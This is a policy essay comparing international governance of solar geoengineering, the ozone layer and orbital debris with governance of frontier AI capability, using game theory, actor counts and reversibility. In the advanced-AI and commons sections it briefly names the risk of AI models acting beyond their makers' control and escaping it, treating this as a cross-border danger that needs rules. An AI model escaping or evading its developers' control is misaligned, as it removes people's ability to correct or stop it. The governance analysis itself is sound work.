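# How governance of solar geoengineering, the ozone layer and orbital debris compares with governance of advanced AI

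## The four cases and how to compare them

Solar geoengineering, ozone depletion and orbital debris are problems of international governance in which the actions of a few states or companies affect people who take no part in them, have not agreed to them and cannot escape the effects. Such a danger is a no-opt-out risk. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also poses one if the more serious warnings about it are right, and people drafting rules for AI have looked for designs to copy from older regimes. They are working on AI capability governance, meaning rules on how capable AI systems may become, who may build them and under what safeguards, rather than rules on particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

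### Ozone depletion

The ozone layer is a band of the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, where ozone gas absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. From the 1930s manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants, and later as spray-can propellants, solvents and foaming agents. CFCs were useful because they react with almost nothing, but this also means they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions don't use it up. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, including in countries that never made CFCs.

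The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this mechanism in 1974. Eleven years later, governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and the exchange of information but set no limits. Two months after the first signatures, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a binding treaty that sets dated cuts in the production and consumption of listed chemicals, and its formulas and voting rule have let the parties tighten it several times since. Every member state of the United Nations belongs to it. *Solar radiation modification*, a briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, confirms that ozone-depleting gases are now declining as a result of these agreements.

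### Solar radiation modification

Solar radiation modification (SRM), the technical name for solar geoengineering, means reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. By far the most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or a similar substance about 20 kilometres up, where it would form fine particles that scatter a little of the incoming light. Volcanoes already do this. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet's surface by 0.2 to 0.6°C over the following year, according to Poulin (2026), in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The particles fall out within a year or so. The Royal Society estimates that to keep the planet about 1°C cooler, aircraft would have to deliver roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Pinatubo released,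 possibly for many decades.

SAI would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would go on acidifying. Average rainfall would fall more than if emission cuts had produced the same cooling. Poulin says SRM would not stop sea-level rise either, but the Royal Society finds robust evidence that coordinated SRM could reduce it, with uncertainty about the ice sheets. Other states worry most about regional harm. Climate models cannot yet predict with confidence whose rainfall would shift, and deployment by a single party in one hemisphere could cause large changes far away. SAI would also speed up some of the reactions that destroy ozone, which physically links this case to the ozone case. If a large programme stopped abruptly, the masked warming would return quickly (termination shock).

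Nobody is doing solar geoengineering at a scale that affects the climate. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", told the US environmental regulator in 2025 that its balloons had released about a tenth of a ton of sulphur dioxide. The eruption of Pinatubo released well over ten million tons. Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million, and the British government's research agency ARIA is spending £57 million on SRM studies, including a few small outdoor experiments. The low price helps explain the interest. Poulin reports estimates for SAI from $500 million a decade to $2.5 billion a year, which many states could afford on their own, making them potential "free drivers".

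No treaty deals specifically with SAI, and no existing one clearly covers it, as Smith (2022) noted in *Governance of SRM and SAI*. Some scholars and governments favour an international agreement not to use SRM at all, but some researchers oppose this. The binding laws passed since then are local. Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, amid a wave of American state bills that Poulin traces partly to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory. The company Stardust has published principles for its own conduct. In *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, the non-profit Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG) objects that Stardust began testing before it released them, and that no independent body checks whether it follows them.

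### Orbital debris

Orbital debris consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of both. Objects in low orbit move at more than seven kilometres a second, so a piece the size of a marble can wreck a working spacecraft. Some debris comes from neglect, when operators leave old hardware in orbit with fuel still in its tanks and it later explodes. Some is created deliberately, as in 2007, when China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a missile test and left more than three thousand trackable pieces. Two years later, a working American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided over Siberia. Fragments raise the odds of further collisions, which make more fragments, and every operator in the same band of altitude bears the risk, even if it disposes of its own hardware responsibly. Governments created most of the older debris, but private companies now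 launch most of the satellites, and SpaceX alone runs more than half of those in operation.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is binding, but its rules are general and do not mention debris. It makes each state responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space, and it requires "due regard" for the interests of other states. A dead satellite also stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, so nobody else may remove it without that state's permission. Governments have agreed only voluntary guidelines on debris itself. The UN committee on outer space adopted mitigation guidelines in 2007 and a broader set on long-term sustainability in 2019. Some states write such guidelines into the licences they issue, which makes them binding at home. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission decided that low-orbit satellites under its licence must come down within five years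 of the end of their mission, instead of the twenty-five allowed by the older international norm.

### Advanced AI

Frontier developers, a small number of mostly American and Chinese companies, train general-purpose AI models on very large clusters of specialised chips. They test each model, then sell access to it or publish its weights, the numbers that make the model work, which anyone can then copy. People fear two broad kinds of harm. Someone may use a capable model to break into computer networks or design a weapon, or the model itself may act in ways its makers did not intend and cannot easily stop. Either harm would spread beyond the developer's country. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, writes in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) that single countries struggle to constrain AI effectively,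 "yet no nation can remain unaffected".

International commitments on AI capability are voluntary. They include the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which both came out of government summits, and the accords of 2026. The leading companies have also published frameworks that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it. Some rules on AI are legally binding. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that operate there, and the Council of Europe has opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. But the treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and no international agreement in force limits how capable a system may be.

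### Unequal evidence

The three older cases differ in how much of a track record they offer. The ozone regime worked, so the features of the Montreal Protocol were part of a success, though nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. The debris regime partly works. Governments have agreed on norms and many operators follow them, but the number of fragments keeps rising. SRM hardly has a regime at all, and its literature offers mostly proposals, which readers can judge only on their reasoning because there is no record of results.

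Ozone provides the best evidence but is probably the least like AI, since CFCs were a short list of chemicals with known uses and few makers. Solar geoengineering is much closer. As with AI, its rules have to come before the main harm does, and private money is arriving faster than oversight. But it has almost no governance successes to learn from.

### Who has compared these fields already

Much of the recent comparative work has aimed to help the SRM field. In 2026, DSG ran a series on what the field could learn from other technologies, and *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) uses gene editing, carbon dioxide removal and AI as its starting examples. Those examples do not include ozone or orbital debris, and AI is treated as a source of lessons for SRM.

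The gene-editing instalment, Peterson and Nicholson's *First Comes the Science* (2026), covers CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool that spread to laboratories worldwide after 2012. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and several governments tightened their rules only afterwards. The gene-editing technology most similar to SAI is the gene drive, an edit that spreads through a whole wild population regardless of borders. *Improving risk governance strategies via learning* (Grieger, Wiener and Kuzma, 2024) also compares the two. Peterson and Nicholson point out that gene drives are at least on the agenda of an existing treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, where SAI governance has made little progress.

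Hassan and Peterson (2026), in *From Taboo to Assumed*, describe what happened in carbon removal when investment grew faster than public rules and voluntary standards filled the gap. The projects paid the firms that verified them, and those firms earned more the more they certified. Hassan and Peterson conclude that such schemes tend to look like oversight without providing it. Their argument applies equally well to an AI auditor that depends on fees from AI companies.

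On 8 and 9 June 2026, DSG and The Institutional Architecture Lab brought nearly twenty researchers and practitioners from AI, public health, energy, climate intervention and other fields to American University in Washington. *Readiness Is Not a Destination* (Peterson, 2026) reports their conclusion that institutions are never fully ready before they have to act, so they should aim for enough information, legitimacy and capacity to act responsibly and still change course. The group also concluded that principles need practical mechanisms to support them, above all monitoring. One participant asked who benefits if governance stays weak, and the group came to think that interested parties may actively maintain a lack of rules. Another said the field has not settled whether solar geoengineering is "the pandemic or the vaccine". The report is an organiser's account of a two-day conversation, so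 it is a better source of questions than of findings. DSG's own summary of lessons for solar geoengineering from other risky technologies, *Governance and Policy Resources*, is similarly general. It says that treaties can stop a state from acting alone but may take decades, that voluntary codes are quick but lack enforcement, and that some mixture may prove most workable.

Writers on AI have mostly drawn on other precedents, especially nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), typical of the more ambitious proposals in this literature, treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections. The World Internet Conference considers a wider range of fields, including nuclear safety,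 climate, trade, public health, and aviation and shipping, but it also leaves out ozone and debris. It concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate" any of the models it considers, because AI is more autonomous, changes faster and reaches into more sectors. It also observes that international rule-making takes years, while AI models change within months or weeks.

### The trouble with analogies, and a way round it

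The main warning in this literature is that the similar size of two dangers is no evidence that a remedy for one will work for the other. One example is the proposal for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which appeals because both technologies could kill on a vast scale. The agency's inspectors look for physical material that is hard to make and hard to hide, and Hatz finds critics repeatedly objecting that software is neither. A more careful version of the proposal would have inspectors count advanced chips as they would count uranium, but chips give off no radiation to detect, and a trained model can be copied without being trained again. Any claim about what the nuclear treaties achieved also rests on a single case, because nobody can observe the Cold War without them.

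Hatz makes a good argument that comparison is still useful, because we learn something from finding out that a successful policy would fail for AI, and why. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. That history is useful to anyone drafting an AI agreement in a country that leads in AI, despite the differences between uranium and software. Peterson and Nicholson similarly offer their cases as "orientation rather than prediction".

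It is safer to compare one design feature at a time than to ask whether AI is like ozone or like debris. The first step is to state the feature exactly. The second is to identify its transfer condition, the circumstance without which it would have failed. The third is to check whether that condition holds for AI or whether someone could create it. Two domains can differ in nearly every respect and still share that condition, or resemble each other closely and lack it. The second step is the least reliable because it requires a judgement about causes, often from a single case.

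In a phase-out such as the Montreal Protocol's, governments set dates by which production of something must fall and then stop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus on the risk, the existence of alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made joining attractive to poorer countries. For a phase-out, the alternatives matter most. People wanted cold food and didn't care whether CFCs were used to provide it, so they lost little by giving up CFCs once other chemicals did the job. But in 1987 industry had no replacement ready for a number of important uses, and the prospect of binding cuts was a large part of why chemical firms finished developing them. The phase-out therefore required substitutes that industry was able to develop, even if they weren't yet on the market.

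For general-purpose AI even this weaker condition looks unmet. Buyers of a frontier model want its capability, which is also the source of the danger. A model that can find flaws in a company's software so that engineers can fix them can find the same flaws for a thief, and no developer can reliably supply the first ability without the second. The condition may hold for some narrow tasks. A laboratory that wants to predict the shapes of proteins can use a system built only for that, and would lose little if general models became unavailable for the purpose. A phase-out on the Montreal pattern could therefore work for tasks that narrow systems already do well. For other tasks, governments would be asking people to give up the capability they were paying for, which the Protocol never had to do.

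## What it means that nobody can opt out

A phase-out removes a danger by replacing its source. If industry cannot replace the source, governments have to deal with the actors who create the danger. The number of actors then matters, as does whether each gains more by holding back or going ahead.

### Risks, goods and ordinary pollution

People exposed to a no-opt-out risk cannot protect themselves by staying out of the activity that creates it or refusing to consent to that activity, and they have no affordable way to move out of range.

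Economists have older terms that sound similar but classify goods rather than risks, using two properties. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) explains these properties and then examines how well they fit outer space. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. A common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, is rivalrous but not excludable, so each fisher has a reason to catch the fish before others do. A public good, such as the signal from GPS satellites, is neither. A club good, such as a video streaming service, is excludable but not rivalrous.

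A no-opt-out risk is most like a public good, except that people want to be rid of it. Nobody can be shielded from it individually, and one person's exposure does not reduce another's. The collapse of a fishery need not create such a risk, because people who neither fish nor eat fish can mostly ignore the loss.

An ordinary cross-border harm affects fewer people than one nobody can opt out of. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal, which ordered compensation and limits on the fumes. The two governments could settle the matter because they could name the smelter, the farms and a sum of money. Nobody could have done that for CFCs, which came from factories in many countries and harmed people in all of them.

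| What people share | Does one user leave less for others? | Can somebody keep others out? | Can a country opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ozone layer | No | No | No |
| The planet's temperature | No | No | No |
| Usable orbits | Yes | No | Only by doing without satellites |
| AI capability | No | Yes | Yes, by not using it |
| Safety from severe AI accidents and misuse | No | No | No |

Orbital debris fits the definition least well, because an operator can leave a crowded band of altitude for an emptier one. But most countries depend on other people's satellites for navigation and weather forecasts, so they would lose from a ruined orbit even if they had never launched anything. AI needs two rows because a country can opt out of the benefit but not the danger. It can refuse to buy a company's model and could still be harmed by a pathogen that someone elsewhere designs with the model's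 help.

### Free riders and free drivers

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit and leaves others to pay for it. Suppose ten states can each cut their pollution at a cost of 3, and each cut gives every one of the ten a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone pays 3 and gets 1, so it loses 2. If all ten act, each pays 3 and gets 10, a gain of 7. But a state that stays out while the other nine act gets 9 and pays nothing. Each state is better off by 2 if it does not cut, whatever the others do. Without an agreement, no state cuts, and each misses the gain of 7.

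A free driver can set the outcome for everyone on its own, because acting costs it little relative to what it gains. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, modelled this for SAI. Suppose three states want SAI to cool the planet by 0, 0.5 and 1.0°C, and each can add cooling but none can remove it. The state that wants the most cooling will add whatever is still needed to reach 1.0°C, and everyone gets that amount. An LSE blog post uses game theory to analyse the case where states can also remove cooling.

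Suppose each state's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wanted and the cooling it got. At 1°C of cooling, the states that wanted 0, 0.5 and 1°C have losses of 1, 0.25 and 0, or 1.25 in total. At the middle value of 0.5°C, their losses would be 0.25, 0 and 0.25, or 0.5 in total. Adding more moderate states would not change the temperature, because the state that wants the most cooling sets it. One extra state that wanted 2°C would double the cooling for everybody. Weitzman's remedy was a supermajority vote.

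In this example, the state that wants the most cooling gains only 0.25 by increasing global cooling from 0.5 to 1.0°C. It will go ahead alone if the extra cooling and any punishment together cost it less than that. Economists have since built many models of this choice. *Challenges and Opportunities of Solar Geoengineering for Climate Governance* (Furini and Finus, 2026) reviews them for conditions that would let states avoid or soften the free-driver problem.

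Ozone depletion was a free-rider problem, and so is most orbital debris. An operator that carries spare fuel to bring down its dead satellite pays the whole cost, while everyone using that orbit shares the benefit. A missile test that shatters a satellite is closer to free driving, because one government quickly raises the risk for everyone.

AI has both problems. A developer that spends months on safety testing bears the delay itself, while everybody shares the protection. A developer that releases a much more capable model sets the level of risk for everybody. The state that wants a cooler planet seeks the shared outcome itself, whereas this developer wants revenue or a lead over its rivals and creates the risk as a side effect. Training a frontier model is expensive, but the definition compares cost with expected gain, and investors expect the gain to be larger.

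A subsidy that draws hesitant states into a treaty can reduce free riding, because it gets reluctant actors to do more. It may have no effect on a free driver, because the aim there is to make the keenest actor do less.

### The unilateralist's curse

Free drivers cause trouble because they want different things from everyone else, but actors who all want the same thing can also end up with a bad outcome. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several actors each have the power to do something that affects everyone, and each honestly estimates whether it would do more good than harm. Every estimate contains some error, and the action goes ahead if any one actor judges it worthwhile, so in effect the most optimistic actor decides. Solar geoengineering is one of their examples.

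Suppose the action is harmful, and each of *n* actors has an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that they all hold back is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 10% with two actors, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty, even though each actor's chance of going ahead is still 5%.

Real actors do not make independent errors. If they all rely on the same studies, they will mostly be wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance stays at 5% however many actors there are. Rivalry can raise the chance again, because an actor that sees a competitor about to move may decide to go first. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, but they also race each other, so it is hard to say whether the simple formula overestimates or underestimates the chance for them.

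Bostrom and his colleagues advise an actor that sees others holding back to treat their restraint as evidence against its own estimate. This is sensible advice for actors who share an aim, but it won't restrain a free driver, who knows that the others disagree and wants the outcome anyway.

### Who could cool the planet alone

Both problems get worse as more actors become capable. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) counted the actors capable of carrying out one demanding scenario, in which SAI makes the planet 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise have been. They do not think this would be wise. The scenario would require one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft. These aircraft, which do not yet exist, would have to carry heavy loads into the stratosphere.

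They therefore asked which states have companies that could build the airframes or the engines, and found ten: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. They counted states rather than companies because aerospace firms depend too heavily on government orders and money to build such a fleet against their governments' wishes. On this reasoning, a billionaire could not do it either, since he would have to buy the aircraft from one of those firms. The fleet would also need bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Six of the ten states already have access to such bases, and the authors think the others could probably arrange it.

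A state also has to keep the aircraft flying while other governments try to stop it. Horton and colleagues believe that only the United States and China could do so against strong opposition. India, for example, makes medicines for much of the world from Chinese ingredients, which China could cut off with little harm to itself. The two superpowers could stop any of the other eight. Horton and colleagues say nobody can know in advance how a dispute between the two would end.

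They checked this against three Cold War episodes. Both superpowers wanted scientific research in Antarctica, and it went ahead. Both came to oppose nuclear tests in the atmosphere and, with Britain, gave them up by treaty in 1963. France and China refused to join the treaty, but France moved its tests underground in 1974 and China did the same in 1980. They did so under foreign pressure and with some American technical help, though the evidence for help to China is circumstantial.

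In the third episode, the US Air Force wanted to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the Soviet Union demanded that states have a veto over such experiments and threatened to destroy the needles. The Americans launched them anyway in 1963. As a compromise, the Outer Space Treaty later required states to consult one another before such experiments, but no state has ever formally invoked that requirement.

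Three cases are weak evidence for a theory when its proponents chose them, but they do give some idea of how long holdouts take to stop. Even though both superpowers opposed atmospheric testing, the last holdout took seventeen years to stop.

The count of ten is disputed. In reply to Horton's mailing-list announcement of the article, *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering* (2025), Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, said he would have left out Canada, India and Brazil because they do not make the engines, which are harder to develop than airframes and harder to buy from an unwilling seller. Smith agreed about the engines and said that an earlier draft had drawn the distinction. MacMartin also doubted that cooling at this speed carried "obvious risks", and Horton conceded that the article might have overstated them. If so, a government might find the scenario more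 attractive than the article suggests.

Other objections make the number larger. Horton and colleagues themselves point out that all ten states could start a smaller programme, big enough to affect the global climate but small enough for its sponsor to deny causing significant harm across borders, the threshold in international law. The superpowers might not react, and other governments might change their minds once it was running. Starting would also be easier near the poles, where the stratosphere begins lower. The information service SRM360 says in *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* that modified aircraft could be enough there.

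Cheaper equipment would increase the number of actors capable of SAI more drastically. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) proposes pumping the material up a hose held aloft in the stratosphere, and estimates that a first group could design and prototype one for tens of millions of dollars. That would put SAI within reach of most governments and hundreds of companies, though the paper predicts that almost none of them would try. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, considered large numbers of small high-altitude balloons, which private groups could launch and states would struggle to control. Nobody has shown that either method works at scale, and Horton and colleagues accept that their analysis may not hold if one is shown to.

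Cost rules out fewer actors than the engineering does. Harvard SEAS's *Calculating solar geoengineering's technical costs* puts the average at $2 to 2.5 billion a year over the first fifteen years of a programme, in line with the low estimates that Poulin reports. Full-scale deployment would cost tens of billions a year. Horton and colleagues think major economies could easily afford that, and perhaps even the largest companies and richest individuals could.

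*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Climate researchers as a group seem less confident. In a *New Scientist* poll cited in a HeraldNet opinion column, two-thirds expected somebody to attempt large-scale SRM by 2100, and more than half thought a "rogue actor" would drive it. The poll can't establish whether such an actor could get the necessary aircraft and money, and much depends on whether "rogue" includes a great power acting without permission.

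Capable states may also decide against deploying alone. In SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, Horton argues that a state acting alone would immediately face sanctions or even military strikes, while the benefits would be uncertain, arrive years later and go to everybody. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) argues that the countries most damaged by climate change have the strongest motive to deploy, and suggests that a credible threat from one of them could push others into deploying SAI jointly. Most of those countries are not among the ten capable states. India is the important exception, since it could build the aircraft and already suffers dangerous heat.

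All of this assumes that states would use SAI to cool the planet. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, expect great powers to treat it as an instrument of rivalry. A state that wanted to disrupt rainfall could inject particles in only one hemisphere, so it would not need bases in both. It could also threaten to deploy SAI, or to withhold it, to get something else it wants. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, likewise sees governments and companies increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. If they are right, Horton's comparison of costs and benefits omits the benefit a great power would care about most.

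### How many could build frontier AI

Perhaps half a dozen companies can train an AI model at or near the frontier. Probably only the United States and China, the same two states as for SAI, could carry on against strong opposition. Both have the money, the engineers and the power to ignore everyone else, though China has less access to the best chips.

The argument that states, rather than companies, make the decisions is weaker for AI. An aerospace firm would not build a fleet that its government opposed, partly because the government is its main customer. AI companies earn most of their revenue from private customers, and they decide what to train and when to release it unless a government intervenes. Governments can intervene through chip supplies, licences and the courts, but a count of decision-makers in AI has to include companies as well as states.

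In AI, the actors with a motive to proceed also have the means. The countries most desperate for a cooler planet mostly lack the aircraft to deploy SAI, but the companies able to build frontier models expect to profit from them, and their governments expect to gain power. Horton predicts that a state deploying SAI on its own would face general retaliation, but AI developers face nothing comparable. The best-known foreign penalties, American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, are meant to hold back a rival and do not discourage American companies.

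The number of capable actors is also much less stable in AI. Horton and colleagues could rely on an aerospace industry that has kept many of its features since the Second World War. In AI, staying at the frontier takes more money and computing power each year, which keeps the leading group small, while the cost of matching an earlier frontier falls quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive said training had cost more than $100 million. Twenty-one months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that did better on most tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, not counting the research that led up to it.

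This makes the number of companies at the frontier a poor guide to the risk. Suppose a certain level of capability is enough to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Three companies reach it first, and a government can talk to each of them. Some years later fifty companies have reached it, even if the same three still lead the field. If each company has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing such a model, as assumed above, the chance that at least one does so rises from 14% to 92%. If any of them publishes its model's weights, the number of possible users becomes too large to count. Restraint is therefore easiest to arrange just before the first companies reach a dangerous level, which is also when the evidence of danger is weakest.

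### Is AI capability a commons?

One argument for worldwide rules treats AI capability as a shared commons, like the high seas. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Many users share AI capability, and each one's use leaves less of it, or a worse version, for the rest.
2. Nobody can keep others from using it.
3. The harm from careless use falls on everyone.
4. The world already recognises shared domains of this kind, such as outer space, as global commons and governs them jointly.
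5. AI capability therefore needs a global regime.

AI capability does not run out with use. When one hospital uses a model to read scans, the model works just as well for the next hospital. Chips and electricity do run short, but they are private goods that companies buy and sell, and a chip shortage slows development. Overfishing reduces the number of fish, whereas competition in AI increases capability and possibly reduces safety.

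A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can easily withhold the model's benefits by closing a customer's account or refusing to serve a whole country, so access to the model is a club good. Published weights are different, because their owner can't take back the copies. But the owner chose to publish them, whereas nobody has ever been able to choose whom the ozone layer protects.

Many of the harms from AI stay local. If a city's welfare office uses a faulty model to decide who gets benefits, people in that city suffer, and their own courts and legislature can deal with it. Engineered pathogens, self-spreading cyberattacks and AI systems that escape their makers' control would cross borders. That is a reason for international rules on those specific dangers, which would be narrower than a global regime for AI capability as a whole.

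States do not agree that even outer space, which sounds like the safest comparison, is a global commons. Martinez and Johnson of the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation in Washington, searched the five UN space treaties and found that none of them uses the term "global common". The Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore and use space and forbids any state to claim territory there, but it does not make space the joint property of humanity. The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closest, by calling the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind", but only 17 states now belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China never ratified it. In 2020 an American executive order rejected the description of space as a global commons.

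Martinez and Johnson also cite a study of space cooperation agreements, which found that richer countries tend to use this language less. They conclude that the label does little practical good, and that governments would do better to agree on what counts as responsible behaviour. Some of their reasoning is about words, such as the remark that a global commons ought to be on the globe, but the political finding is harder to dismiss. The states most able to use a shared domain are the least willing to call it common property, and the states that lead in AI have the same reason to refuse.

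International rules on AI are justified because safety from severe AI accidents and misuse is a public good. Cuts in pollution add up, so one country's extra effort can make up for another's neglect. But one careless developer of a dangerous AI model can undo the caution of all the others, which makes AI safety what the economist Jack Hirshleifer called a weakest-link public good. The rules therefore have to bind every actor able to build or release such a model. For now, that means a few companies and the governments that can control them. Other states could stay outside without weakening the rules, as long as dangerous development did not move there, but they would still bear the risk and would have good reason to demand a say.

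## How far mistakes can be undone, and how fast

The first rules for a new danger usually contain mistakes, because the people who write them do not yet know how the danger behaves. How much those mistakes matter depends on three separate things. Harm is reversible if whatever was damaged can return to roughly its earlier state. An activity is stoppable if the people doing it can end it without intolerable consequences. Rules are correctable if governments can fix a mistake before it does unacceptable harm.

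Governments can correct a mistaken rule in time only if they detect the mistake, agree on a better rule and see that rule work before the harm becomes unacceptable. If these three steps take *d*, *a* and *e* years, and the harm becomes unacceptable after *h* years, then *d* + *a* + *e* must be less than *h*.

### Ozone: quick to stop, slow to heal

Countries were able to stop producing CFCs, but the damage takes much longer to reverse because the gases stay in the air. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The US atmospheric agency NOAA gives lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11, 93 for CFC-113 and 102 for CFC-12. About 37% of a gas is left after one lifetime, so if all emissions of CFC-12 had ended in 1987, roughly two-thirds of the CFC-12 in the air then would still be there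 today.

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The size of the hole in a single year can be a poor guide to this trend. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, which NOAA (2026) attributes to unusual weather, and it would have been larger still with the chlorine levels of 2000.

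The Protocol also contained a mistake that went uncorrected for decades. Its limits do not cover CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would shrink. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that the use has grown instead and that typically 3.6% leaks. It estimates that without new measures the leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. People who develop skin cancer in the meantime will not get their health back when the ozone returns, but the layer is still recovering and governments can still limit the leaks.

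### Debris: altitude decides

The thin air in low orbit slows objects until they fall and burn up. NASA's rule of thumb is that debris below 600 kilometres comes down within several years, debris at 800 kilometres often takes centuries, and debris above 1,000 kilometres usually stays up for a thousand years or more. India destroyed a satellite with a missile at about 280 kilometres in 2019, and nearly all the trackable pieces were gone within a couple of years. Most of the fragments from China's 2007 missile test, at about 860 kilometres, are still in orbit.

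In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned, in *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*, that collisions could come to produce debris faster than the atmosphere removes it. A simplified version of their reasoning takes a band of altitude that holds *N* objects, each of which stays up for *τ* years on average. Drag removes *N*/*τ* objects a year. Collisions depend on the number of possible pairs, so they add about *kN*² fragments a year, where *k* combines the chance that two objects meet with the number of pieces they make. If nobody launches anything more:

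d*N*/d*t* = *kN*² − *N*/*τ*

In a simple model of an orbital band, collisions add *kN*² objects a year, where *N* is the number of objects in the band, and each object stays in orbit for an average of *τ* years. Without new launches, *N* falls if it is below 1/(*kτ*) and rises if it is above. If objects last 5 years in a low band and 200 years in a high one, and *k* is the same in both, the high band passes the threshold with one-fortieth as many objects. The growth would take decades because large collisions may be years apart.

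The European Space Agency's 2025 *Space Environment Report* counted about 40,000 tracked objects and estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces are larger than a centimetre. It concluded that debris would keep increasing even if all launches stopped, because break-ups add fragments faster than old ones fall. Spacecraft might one day remove the largest dead objects, but removal is still experimental, and the state that registered each object would have to agree.

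More launches may also slow the ozone layer's recovery, because rocket exhaust contains soot and, if the fuel is solid, chlorine. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that 2,040 launches a year would thin the ozone layer by 0.29% on average and by 3.9% over Antarctica in spring. For comparison, the world's ozone is still about 2% below its level before CFCs.

### SAI: easy to stop, dangerous to stop suddenly

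An operator could end SAI by grounding the aircraft. The masking effect would disappear within one to three years, according to *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), which was written mostly by people who work for Stardust. Temperatures would take longer to catch up because the oceans warm slowly. The Royal Society expects the climate to return to near its unmasked state in one to two decades.

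Termination shock is dangerous because the planet would warm so quickly. If SAI had been masking 1°C of warming, temperatures would rise by 0.5 to 1°C per decade as the masking wore off, on top of any warming from new emissions. The current rate is about 0.25°C per decade. Farmers and engineers could adapt to some of this, but forests and coral reefs cannot move or evolve that fast. If SAI had been masking only 0.1°C, hardly anyone would notice when it ended.

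Researchers disagree about how likely an abrupt stop to solar geoengineering is. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that states could make one very unlikely. The cooling would persist for some months after the last flight, several countries would have both the means and a strong motive to resume, and they could keep spare equipment ready. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2024), Tang and Kemp accept that the cooling would last several months but worry about disasters that last longer. A solar storm on the scale of the 1859 Carrington Event, for example, would probably arrive with less than a day's warning and could cut off electricity and satellite navigation for months or years. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could also ground the fleet, and survivors would then face rapid warming as well.

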